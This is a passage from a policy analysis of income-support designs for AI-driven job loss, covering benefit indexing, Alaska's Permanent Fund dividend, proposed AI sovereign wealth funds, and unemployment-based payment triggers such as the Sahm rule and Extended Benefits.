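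Wages have mattered less to recent benefit increases. The pension rose by 3.1 percent in September 2026 and JobSeeker by 2 percent, but National Seniors Australia's *Largest Age Pension increase since 2023* (2026) attributes the difference to prices. Pensions follow the higher of the general price index and a special index of living costs for pensioners and other benefit recipients. The special index includes unemployed people's spending, but JobSeeker doesn't follow it.

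JobSeeker will be less than half of the pension by 2063 if earnings grow by 3.7 percent a year and prices by 2.5 percent, as the Australian government's long-term projections assume. To stop this, the Economic Inclusion Advisory Committee's *2026 Report to Government* (2026) recommends indexing working-age payments the same way as pensions. The committee, which advises the government before each budget, wants JobSeeker raised to 90 percent of the pension before that change. The department estimates that raising it in four annual steps would cost A$16.4 billion over four years, while researchers at the Australian National University estimate A$19.4 billion.

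The university's model estimates that almost 320,000 fewer people would be in poverty by the fourth year. On average, recipients would lose 46.4 cents of each extra dollar they earned to taxes and lower benefits, compared with 44 cents now. By this measure, the incentive to work would weaken only slightly, although the measure leaves out the effect of having more money while unemployed. A single adult on JobSeeker gets 43 percent of what a full-time minimum-wage job pays after tax, including the employer's pension contribution, so there is some room to raise the payment.

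#### The links compared

These rules would produce quite different payments even in the same economy. Suppose average pay grows by 4 percent a year for twenty years, negotiated wages by 3 percent and prices by 2 percent.

| Rule | Annual increase | Payment relative to average pay after 20 years (start = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian pension at its wage floor | 4.0% | 100 |
| Danish benefits | 3.7% | 94 |
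| Dutch benefits, with no freezes | 3.0% | 82 |
| JobSeeker and New Zealand benefits since 2024 | 2.0% | 68 |

A transfer linked to a wage measure that leaves out part of pay can thus fall behind workers by more than half as much as one linked to prices. Whether such a law keeps recipients level with workers depends on which wage series it names.

### When wages miss the productivity gain

Even the wage link with no deductions passes on productivity gains only if wages rise with productivity. US productivity rose in the year to mid-2026, but real hourly pay did not. A $500 payment linked to hourly pay would have risen to about $517, which didn't quite cover inflation. Under GM's old formula, using the long-run productivity trend of 2.1 percent, it would have risen to about $529.

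The difference would be much larger if AI raised productivity for a decade while the labor share fell. Suppose output per hour and total output both grow by 4 percent a year for ten years, prices are stable, and the labor share falls from 50 to 40 percent. Output would be 48 percent higher, but average pay would be 18 percent higher.

| The payment follows | Real increase after ten years |
| --- | --- |
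| Prices | 0% |
| Negotiated wages, growing one point a year more slowly than actual pay | 7% |
| Average pay | 18% |
| A fixed improvement factor of 2 percent a year | 22% |
| Brazil's formula with the 2.5 percent cap | 28% |
| Brazil's formula without the cap | 48% |

The payment linked to average pay passes on well under half of the growth in output. The fixed 2 percent improvement factor does little better here, because it is based on a period of slower growth. To share a gain of this size, the payment has to follow measured output or a trend that the government regularly updates.

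## Paying a dividend from a fund: Alaska and the AI fund proposals

A government can also pay people out of assets it owns. A fund payout rule bases payments on the earnings or market value of a publicly owned investment fund, so payments can grow even if wages don't. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from such a fund every year since 1982. In 2026, politicians in the United States and Britain proposed similar funds that would hold stakes in AI.

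### How the Alaska Permanent Fund works

Alaskans voted in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue in a permanent fund. The constitution requires the state to deposit at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties, and a statute raises this to 50 percent for leases after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Understanding the Fund*. The first deposit was $734,000. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion, after a return of 12.42 percent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026.

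The fund has two accounts, which its managers invest together. The principal holds the royalties, and the state can't spend it. The earnings reserve holds realized income, which means interest, rent, stock dividends and profit from sold investments. If the fund bought a share for $100 and it is now worth $150, the $50 gain counts as income only after the managers sell the share. The legislature can spend anything in the earnings reserve.

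None of this income stays in the principal, so the legislature has to add money to it each year to offset inflation, and it doesn't always do so. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the fund realized $8.19 billion in fiscal 2026, but that none of it went into the principal for the second year in a row.

#### The original dividend formula

The formula, which dates from 1982, uses five years of realized income:

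dividend = 50% × 21% × realized income over the last five fiscal years ÷ number of recipients

Alaska's formula makes 21 percent of the fund's total income over five years available, slightly more than an average year's income, and half of that goes to dividends. The amount available can't exceed the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings reserve. Everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay gets the same payment, including children. An earlier law would have paid $50 for each year of residence since statehood in 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it discriminated against newcomers.

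Smoothing over five years delays the effect of a bad year and can make the dividend change at odd times. The fund made its first loss in 2009. In 2012, Newsday reported that the dividend had fallen from $1,174 to $878. The five-year total had included the loss since 2009, but in 2012 a good year, 2007, dropped out. When the loss dropped out in 2014, the dividend more than doubled, from $900 to $1,884.

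For 2026, the formula gives a much larger payment than Alaskans received. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation lists $25.0 billion of realized income over five years. That total includes the very good fiscal 2021, which has since dropped out, but 2026 was about as good, so the total has barely changed. The calculation is then:

- 21 percent of $25 billion is $5.25 billion;
- half of that is about $2.6 billion;
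- divided among 600,000 people, it comes to nearly $4,400 each, before administrative costs.

Alaska paid a dividend of $1,000 plus $200 of energy relief, as it announced in *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

#### The 2018 limit on withdrawals

Until 2018 the state used the fund's earnings mostly for dividends. It then began using them to pay for public services as well, and the legislature limited the total withdrawal:

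maximum withdrawal = 5% × average value of the fund in the first five of the last six fiscal years

(The rate was 5.25 percent for the first three years.) For fiscal 2027, which includes the October 2026 dividend, the average is $79.9 billion, so the state can withdraw $4.0 billion. This is only 4.3 percent of the fund's latest value, because the average lags behind a growing fund. If a fund of AI shares grew by 30 percent a year, the same rule would pay out 2.4 percent of its latest value. The payment would still grow by 30 percent a year, but from a lower level.

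A limit based on market value improves on the original formula because managers can't change the payment by choosing when to sell. But Alaska can still only withdraw what is in the earnings reserve. After several bad years, the state could own a fund worth $80 billion and have almost nothing to spend from it. The fund's trustees want to merge the reserve with the rest of the fund and put a withdrawal limit in the constitution.

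The 2018 law did not replace the dividend formula or specify how to divide the withdrawal between dividends and services. Paying the full formula dividend in 2026 would have used about $2.6 billion of the $4.0 billion. The $1,000 dividend used about $0.6 billion.

### The veto and the yearly contest

Oil prices fell by more than half from mid-2014, leaving Alaska, which had no income tax, with a deficit of several billion dollars. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. State legislator Kevin McCabe recalls in *How does the PFD belong to you?* that the veto cut the expected payment from about $2,052 to $1,022.

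State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. They argued that the statute ordered an automatic transfer to the dividend program, so there was no appropriation for the governor to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for the royalties going into the fund but not for the income coming out. The legislature therefore has to appropriate money for the dividend each year, and the governor can veto that appropriation.

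The dispute was partly about a clause that sends the fund's income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law," which Wielechowski read as allowing an automatic dividend. The court's reading fits the 1976 ballot summary, reproduced by Commonwealth North (2026), in which the income would be "available to be appropriated for expenditure by the State."

Since then, the size of the dividend has been a dominant issue in every legislative session, according to the Juneau Empire. Governor Mike Dunleavy has proposed paying the full formula amount. Some legislators favor splitting the withdrawal equally between dividends and services, which would have given each person about $3,300 in 2026. The legislature has usually chosen a much smaller dividend. Recent payments have been as follows.

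| Year | Dividend | Energy relief | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $1,114 | – | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

All three energy payments came in election years, and the Juneau Empire notes that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in those years since 2020. Six years is a short record, and high oil prices also helped in 2022, but the timing is probably not a coincidence.

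Legislators who want a smaller dividend have a serious argument. The fund pays for more than half of the state services that rely on general revenue, and Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider the old formula unaffordable. Even the $1,000 dividend of 2025 cost the state more than any department except education and health.

Supporters of a full dividend answer that a cut works like a tax of the same amount on every resident. In 2026 the difference between the formula amount and the $1,000 dividend was nearly $3,400 a person, or more than $13,000 for a family of four. Economists at the University of Alaska Anchorage found in 2016 that, of the main ways to close the state's deficit, cutting the dividend would take the largest share of the poorest households' income. An income tax would spread the cost more fairly, but the legislature abolished Alaska's in 1980 and has not brought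 it back.

### What the dividend follows

The original formula tied the dividend, with a delay, to returns on investments around the world, which have little to do with how productive Alaskans are. The state lost jobs for about three years from late 2015, but under the formula the dividend would have risen from $2,072 in 2015 to nearly $3,000 in 2018. Such a dividend can be useful because it doesn't fall just when the local economy does. A fund could also let a country that buys most of its AI from abroad collect gains that hardly appear in domestic output.

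Since 2016 the legislature has set the dividend, within what the fund can pay. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or about $3,400 at today's prices. Output per person in the United States has more than doubled in real terms since then. The fund has also grown enormously, but more and more of that growth has gone to public services. A growing fund therefore can't guarantee a growing payment, though the smaller dividend doesn't prove that Alaskans are worse off, because some of those services are worth more to recipients than cash.

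The dividend doesn't depend on need either. It rises after good years in the stock market, not when fuel becomes expensive, and someone in a remote village with very high heating costs gets the same amount as someone in Anchorage. The state decided on energy relief payments separately, and those payments were also equal for everyone.

### Whether recipients work less

In a 2022 article in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how the dividend affects work. Nearly all Alaskans receive it, so Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the first dividend. For employment, most of the weight went to Utah and Wyoming. They estimated the dividend's effect as the difference between Alaska and this average after 1982. To see how large a difference could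 arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for states that had no dividend.

Between 1982 and 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic control, which is not a detectable effect. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17 percent. Some people may have cut their hours, and others who would not have worked may have taken part-time jobs. Jones and Marinescu suggest that recipients' spending created jobs in local businesses, and that this offset any tendency to work less. Consistent with this, employment results were better in industries that sell locally than in those that sell outside the state.

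The employment estimate has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 3 percentage points, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. It also relies on only about five years of data from before the dividend to match the states, and Alaska abolished its income tax during those years, which may itself have encouraged work. A later study by Mouhcine Guettabi and two coauthors found that in the months after each payment, the dividend raised employers' demand for workers but reduced people's willingness to work. On balance, an extra $1,000 per person reduced total work by about 0.8 percent over a year.

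Both studies suggest that a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year causes few people to quit their jobs, but they are weak evidence about a payment large enough to live on. Alaska's dividend also adds to spending in the state because the money comes from oil and worldwide investments. A dividend funded by taxing the same population that receives it would create fewer local jobs, because the tax would reduce spending.

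### Senator Sanders's AI fund

Alaska built its fund by saving surplus revenue from royalties it was already receiving. A federal AI fund would be harder to create, according to Fortune (2026), because the US government has no surplus to invest. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to get around this by having companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash, much as Varoufakis had suggested.

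The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI models, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would issue enough new shares to give the government 50 percent ownership. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million, halving its existing owners' stake. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. If a company later issued more shares, it would have to give the fund enough to keep the fund's stake at 50 percent.

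#### Where the thousand dollars comes from

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,045 a person, as Columbia Gorge News also calculates. The estimate assumes that Congress uses the entire payout for cash, but the bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing.

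The source of the $350 billion a year is less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. Unless the commission running the fund chose to sell some anyway, the cash would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. Growing technology companies tend to pay small dividends or none, because they reinvest their profits. The table shows what a $7 trillion fund would receive.

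| Companies' dividends as a percentage of share value | Fund's cash income | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $104 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $209 |
| 2% | $140 billion | $418 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,045 |

The other shareholders would get the same dividends on their half, so at a 5 percent rate the companies would pay out $700 billion a year in total. If investors value the companies at 30 times their annual profit, they earn about $470 billion a year. They would have to pay out more than they earn while also building data centers. A payout of $1,000 a person therefore requires selling shares, much higher profits or money from elsewhere in the budget.

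The $7 trillion figure also depends on the companies still being worth $14 trillion after the law took effect. The government would appoint directors who could pursue worker welfare, public safety and environmental goals even if that reduced profits. Sanders sees this public control as a main purpose of the bill. It may be worth having, but it could also lower the value of the shares. If they lost 30 percent of their value, a 5 percent payout would be about $730 a person.

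To provide a living income, the fund would have to grow a great deal. Paying everyone $1,000 a month at a 5 percent payout would take about $80 trillion, more than eleven times the initial estimate of the fund's size. Sanders's office describes the first payments as only a start. Rapid growth in AI profits would increase them without anyone needing to measure AI's contribution to productivity.

#### Repeating Alaska's mistake

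The bill sets the total payout at 5 percent of the fund's average value during a single year. This smooths payments much less than Alaska's rule does, so they would rise faster in a boom and fall faster afterward. More importantly, Congress would have to appropriate the money each year and decide how much of it to pay in cash. Alaska's legislature has had that choice since the 2017 ruling and has set the dividend far below the formula amount. A drafter who wants a dependable dividend should specify its share of the withdrawal, for example half, in the same law that limits the total.

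#### Too much in one industry

Alaska's fund owns stocks, bonds, property and private companies in many countries, while Sanders's fund would start with only AI companies, some of which may never make much money. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Ethan Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be interested in public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in becoming profitable.

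Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose an investment of its own. But the public would own half the shares, and a 40 percent fall in their value would eventually mean a 40 percent smaller payout.

There is still a good case for concentrating the fund in AI, as a hedge against lost wages. If AI takes over a lot of work and its owners become very rich, the fund will be worth the most when people most need the payment. The payment will be small if AI disappoints, but most people will still have their wages.

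The hedge works only if the profits go to companies the fund owns. Competition between AI developers could push prices so low that most of the gain goes to their customers, such as banks, retailers and drug companies. Workers could then lose income to AI while the fund earned little. A fund that owned shares in every industry would still collect part of the gain. It would also lose less in a slump confined to AI. If 30 percent of its money were in AI companies and their value halved, the fund would lose 15 percent. Gradually selling some AI shares to buy others would be a sensible compromise. It would raise cash but reduce the public's control of the AI companies.

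Common ownership could affect prices too. The American Action Forum, a center-right research institute, objects that putting government representatives with the same goals on the boards of rival companies could lead to widespread coordination. The bill forbids such coordination, but the institute doubts anyone could enforce the ban. Weaker competition would make the dividend larger, but people would pay for the increase through higher prices.

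Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, though the general idea has wider support. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund, and Vice President JD Vance said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash payments, according to Tom's Hardware.

### A British fund without British AI giants

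Britain has few large AI companies to take shares from. The New Statesman argues that the country therefore can't even begin to have the American debate about public ownership. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) also calls for a different British model.

Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would expand the government's existing Sovereign AI Fund and take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. Foreign companies also need these assets to operate in Britain. Another 315 data-center projects had applied for grid connections by July, and Microsoft was among the firms being offered connection dates as late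 as 2033. If the government can speed up a connection, it could do so in exchange for shares.

Sanders bases the public's claim on the books, art, code and conversations used to train AI, while Byrne emphasizes what the state contributes now. *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, another of Byrne's articles, lists public research, government contracts, planning permission and finance from the British Business Bank. Byrne's claim is narrower but easier to put into a contract, since each company gets something specific in return. The risk is that officials approve unsuitable projects because the fund would profit from them.

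The fund would also need to be large to pay a noticeable dividend. Paying roughly 69 million people £100 a year each would require a fund of nearly £140 billion at a 5 percent payout. Byrne writes that investors expect AI to create fortunes worth hundreds of billions of pounds. If those fortunes totaled £500 billion and the fund obtained a tenth of them, it could pay each person about £36 a year. The money might do more good if it were spent in a few towns near the data centers, or left in the fund to grow for a decade or two.

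*A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence*, published on Lib Dem Voice, proposes a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would buy shares in leading AI firms. Britain has few such firms, but the fund could buy listed shares in foreign ones. The government would have to pay for the shares through taxes or borrowing. If it borrowed, the public would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt.

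### The objection to equal payments

Alaska pays a millionaire and a homeless person the same dividend. This looks wasteful if the aim is to help people who need money. The $350 billion in Sanders's plan could pay about $5,200 a year to each person in the poorest fifth of the US population instead of $1,045 to everyone. A government could also spend the money on disabled people or on retraining workers displaced by AI.

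One reply is that an equal payment still raises poorer people's incomes by a larger percentage, as Ghatak and Muralidharan estimated for their Indian dividend. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for Alaska's dividend, points out in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026) that the richest fifth of American households received an average of about $10,200 from interest, dividends, rent and other property in 2024, compared with about $1,300 for the middle fifth. Alaska's dividend gives everyone some property income. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year.

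The effect on inequality also depends on who gives up the money. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares held by households, so they would lose most from a tax paid in shares, and many of them would get back only a tiny part of that loss as a dividend. Equal payments can therefore reduce inequality a great deal. Targeting the same revenue at poor people would reduce it further, though, so how to use the money remains an open question.

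Targeting has drawbacks too. If the $5,200 payment shrank to zero as a person's income rose by $26,000, recipients would lose 20 cents of each extra dollar they earned, on top of any taxes and other benefit reductions. The government would have to check incomes, and some eligible people would never apply. An equal dividend avoids these problems. It is also easier to defend as a return on something everyone owns, since shareholders receive dividends whatever their income.

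These are good reasons for making a modest dividend equal, but not for replacing disability benefits or housing aid with it. The dividend can even harm poor recipients if other programs count it as income. Alaska uses some of the dividend money to replace certain benefits that people lose this way, and a national law would need a similar provision.

A government can also keep the payments equal and tax them. The federal government taxes Alaska's dividend as income, so a person in the top bracket keeps $630 of a $1,000 payment, while a person with little other income keeps all of it.

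## Setting triggers that start or enlarge payments

A trigger is a published threshold that starts, enlarges or ends a payment. Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982, in booms and slumps, but several AI proposals would write a payment into law now and withhold it until a trigger is met, usually a large loss of jobs. The trigger determines when people get money, while an index determines how much. For example, a law could set a payment of $500 a month, adjust it each year in line with output per person, and withhold it until unemployment reaches 10 percent.

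Such a law costs almost nothing if AI never displaces many workers. It may also be easier to pass, because legislators who disagree about what AI will do can still agree on how to respond if many workers are displaced. The drafter has to choose the statistic, the threshold, how long the statistic must stay past it, how payments end, and who certifies that these conditions have been met. Most of the AI proposals specify only one or two of these.

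### What the AI proposals specify

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic sorts its recommendations into three tiers by the unemployment rate, which it chose because it is familiar and published regularly. At about 5 percent, it recommends giving Americans investment accounts and topping up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it recommends extending unemployment insurance and making monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or can't find a first job. In the highest tier, where unemployment exceeds historical peaks, many people would need a lasting replacement for wages. Anthropic names a universal basic income and a wealth fund as candidates but isn't ready to endorse either.

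The framework doesn't specify payment amounts, how long unemployment must stay at a level, or who would declare that the country had moved up a tier. It also doesn't define "historical peaks," which could mean the 14.8 percent reached in April 2020, the highest monthly rate in the official series that starts in 1948, or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933.

OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory." According to the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, one idea is to expand supports, including cash, automatically once disruption from AI exceeds "defined thresholds." The summary doesn't specify a statistic or a figure for these thresholds. The extra support would wind down as the labor market recovered, according to AlgeriaTech's *A 13-Page Blueprint for the Intelligence Age*.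 OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens without waiting for a trigger, but it doesn't specify where the initial funding would come from, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress. His policy memo says payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers" (Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026)). Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labor force participation, falling relative pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. He wants these triggers to replace political discretion, but he gives no numbers for them, and choosing those numbers will itself require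 political discretion. He would also spend some of the money on training and AI oversight, but he doesn't specify the split.

The most complete trigger is in Mills (2025), *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*. It uses a job disruption index:

index = (100 − prime-age employment rate) + (U-6 − U-3) + 2 × (price inflation − wage growth) × prime-age employment rate ÷ 100

The prime-age employment rate is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. U-3 is the official unemployment rate, and U-6 adds people who have recently stopped looking and those who want full-time work but can only find part-time. The index is normally about 22, and Mills estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. If it stays above 37 for six months in a row, companies must start paying a tax in shares or cash, which funds payments to individuals and replaces some lost government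 revenue. The tax could end when the index falls to 33.

A reading of 37 is very high. If the U-6 term is 7 and wages grow one point faster than prices, as they usually do, the index passes 37 only when prime-age employment falls from its usual 80 percent to below 69 percent, meaning nearly 15 million people in that age group have lost their jobs. Mills wants a high threshold so that an ordinary recession doesn't set off the tax. But the wage term has the odd effect of making the tax harder to trigger when prices fall. If AI made consumer prices fall by 3 percent a year while wages stayed flat, employment would have to fall to 66 percent, although cheaper goods are little help to someone with no income. Mills leaves open who would qualify for the payments, and their size would depend on how much the tax raised.

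### Extended Benefits

The United States already has a payment with a trigger. Regular unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, and a 1970 program called Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases, when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic points out that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly. Congress has had to pass emergency extensions in repeated downturns.

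One reason is that the basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the percentage of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are currently claiming it. This rate has to reach 5 percent and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. In normal times, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive benefits. If that stayed true in a slump, total unemployment would have to exceed 15 percent before the insured rate reached 5 percent. In 2026, claims have not risen along with unemployment, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. AI could widen this gap, because graduates who never find a first job usually can't claim benefits and so aren't counted in the insured rate.

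States can also adopt a trigger that requires the total unemployment rate to average at least 6.5 percent over three months. Only some states have adopted it, so neighboring states with the same unemployment rate can treat their workers differently.

The worst problem with this trigger is that it also requires the average unemployment rate to be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of one of the two previous years. If unemployment jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there, the extra weeks of benefits end two years later because the rate is no longer rising. Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead, but by the end of 2012 almost no state was still paying Extended Benefits, although national unemployment was close to 8 percent. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, payments under a rule like this would stop just as it became clear that the jobs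 weren't coming back.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed automatic cash payments in recessions. They would start when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate was at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous twelve months. The government would pay 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year, roughly $650 a person today, and later payments would depend on how unemployment changed.

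The rule responds quickly because it measures the rise in unemployment rather than its level. It would have triggered payments on the figures for February 2008, while the three-month average unemployment rate didn't reach 6.5 percent until late that year. But the rule was also triggered in mid-2024, when unemployment had risen partly because more people were looking for work, and no recession followed. Automatic payments at that point would have cost about $200 billion.

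For AI, the greater risk is that the Sahm rule is never triggered. If unemployment rises by 0.4 points a year for ten years, from 4 to 8 percent, it is never 0.5 points above its twelve-month low. A rule for AI therefore also needs a trigger based on the level of unemployment. The US Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to reform Extended Benefits, includes both kinds of trigger. According to the *UI section by section summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, workers would get 13 extra weeks of benefits if the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent in their state or nationally, or if the national average met Sahm's condition. The 5.5 percent test doesn't compare unemployment with earlier years, so a long slump wouldn't end the extra benefits. The federal government would also pay their whole cost instead of half.

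### Cliffs and flickering

Suppose a law pays every adult $500 a month when unemployment is at least 10 percent. If the rate rises from 9.9 to 10.0 percent, the government goes from owing nothing to owing about $135 billion a month. That 0.1-point increase represents about 170,000 more unemployed people and is smaller than the unemployment survey's margin of error, which is at least 0.2 points.

Mills's plan also has a cliff, because the tax rate depends on how far the ratio is above its ordinary level of 22, not how far it is above the threshold of 37. In his example, the rate starts at 0.15 percent of share value a quarter. He assumes shares will be worth $96 trillion in 2032, so crossing the threshold then would raise the tax from zero to $144 billion a quarter.

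A single threshold also makes payments flicker when unemployment stays close to it. There are two repairs. The law can set a lower threshold for ending payments, as Mills does, or it can phase the payment in gradually, for example from zero at 6 percent unemployment to the full amount at 10 percent:

payment = $500 × (unemployment rate − 6) ÷ 4, with a maximum of $500

The table applies each version to six months of made-up figures.

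| Month | Unemployment | Single threshold at 10% | Starts at 10%, ends below 9% | Phased in from 6% to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 9.9% | $0 | $0 | $487.50 |
| February | 10.1% | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| March | 9.8% | $0 | $500 | $475 |
| April | 10.0% | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| May | 9.9% | $0 | $500 | $487.50 |
| June | 10.2% | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The lower exit threshold makes the payment steady enough for people to plan around, but it leaves a cliff at each end. Phasing the payment in removes both cliffs and most of the starting and stopping. This costs more because people start receiving money at 6 percent, and the only way I can see to avoid that is to make the full amount smaller.

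Some bills in Congress already use steps. In the 2025 bill, the extra weeks increase from 13 to 26 and then 39 as unemployment rises, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), introduced in October as a safeguard against AI job losses, would let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake (2026), *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax AI companies at 2 or 3 percent when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and at higher rates as unemployment rises, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The revenue would fund public jobs, not cash payments.

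### How long the threshold must be crossed

Requiring several bad months in a row screens out brief shocks, but it delays help. Under Mills's six-month test, someone who loses a job in the first month has used up 26 weeks of unemployment insurance by the time the tax begins. A draft bill from Senator Brian Schatz has a similar test, which requires unemployment above 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters (Kumaresan (2026), *AI Tax Coming?*).

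Requiring consecutive months also lets a single low month restart the count. If Mills's index is at 40 for three months, dips to 36.9 for one month and then returns to 40, the tax begins after ten months instead of six. A six-month average would have been 39.5 at the end of the sixth month, well over the threshold. An average guards against false alarms with less delay, and a phased-in payment can use a shorter one, perhaps three months, because a false alarm does less harm.

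The law should also cover what happens to people partway through their payments when the trigger turns off. Wyden's bill addresses this in a section on unused weeks of extended benefits. For a payment to all adults, the law could limit each month's reduction to, say, a tenth of the full amount.

### Who certifies it

If the trigger uses a published rate, certifying that it has been met takes only arithmetic. Casar's bill uses the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The law still needs a fallback for missing data. The Bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the survey.

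A trigger that counts only job losses due to AI is much harder to certify. If an insurer closes an office, buys AI software and loses a big client in the same month, nobody can establish which of these led it to lay off a claims clerk. Employers might blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or deny its role if they had to pay for it. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes OpenAI for suggesting temporary help for "industry-specific displacement." It compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. That program's strict eligibility rules kept many people out. A trigger that counts all job losses is better, since people without work need money whatever the cause.

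### Large gains with no trigger crossed

Unemployment measures harm rather than productivity. Output per hour could rise by half in ten years, with most of the gain going to owners of capital, while unemployment stayed the same. An indexed transfer is supposed to share such a gain, but a law that pays only once unemployment reaches 10 percent would pay nothing. In April 2020, by contrast, unemployment reached a record high while output collapsed, so people badly needed money but there was no productivity gain to share.

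The unemployment rate can also miss displacement, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a labor force of 160 million with 8 million unemployed, the rate is 5 percent. If 10 million workers lose their jobs and stop looking, the labor force shrinks to 150 million and the rate rises only to 5.3 percent. That economy would still be in Anthropic's lowest tier, although Anthropic also recommends watching participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share.

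Those other statistics also have problems as triggers. Participation falls as a population ages, so the prime-age employment rate is the better choice. The US labor share reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, partly because output prices rose sharply, so a trigger set at the previous record would already have fired. Bores's productivity trigger comes closest to detecting large gains that occur without layoffs, but it depends on an estimate of AI's contribution that nobody can make reliably.

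### A two-part rule

A rule can use job loss to start the payment and output to set its size:

payment = full amount × (output per person now ÷ output per person in the base year) × activation

activation = (78 − prime-age employment rate) ÷ 8, but never below 0 or above 1

Output per person is measured in current money. Payments start when the three-month average of the prime-age employment rate falls below 78 percent, and they reach the full amount at 70 percent. These numbers are only illustrative.

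This still pays nothing if output soars and everyone keeps a job. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu suggests a way to address this by combining temporary insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small cash benefit for everyone, which the government could enlarge if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. The equivalent in the formula is to pay a fifth of the full amount at all times and let the trigger control the rest, by replacing activation with 0.2 + 0.8 × activation. With a full amount of $500 a month in the base year, the two versions pay as follows.

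| Output per person (base year = 100) | Prime-age employment | Trigger only | With a fifth always paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 80% | $0 | $100 |
| 150 | 80% | $0 | $150 |
| 150 | 74% | $375 | $450 |
| 150 | 70% | $750 | $750 |
| 95 | 74% | $237.50 | $285 |

The permanent part would cost about 1 percent of GDP and the full payment about 5 percent. Both percentages stay the same as output grows, but that doesn't establish whether the government could raise the money in an economy with fewer wages to tax.

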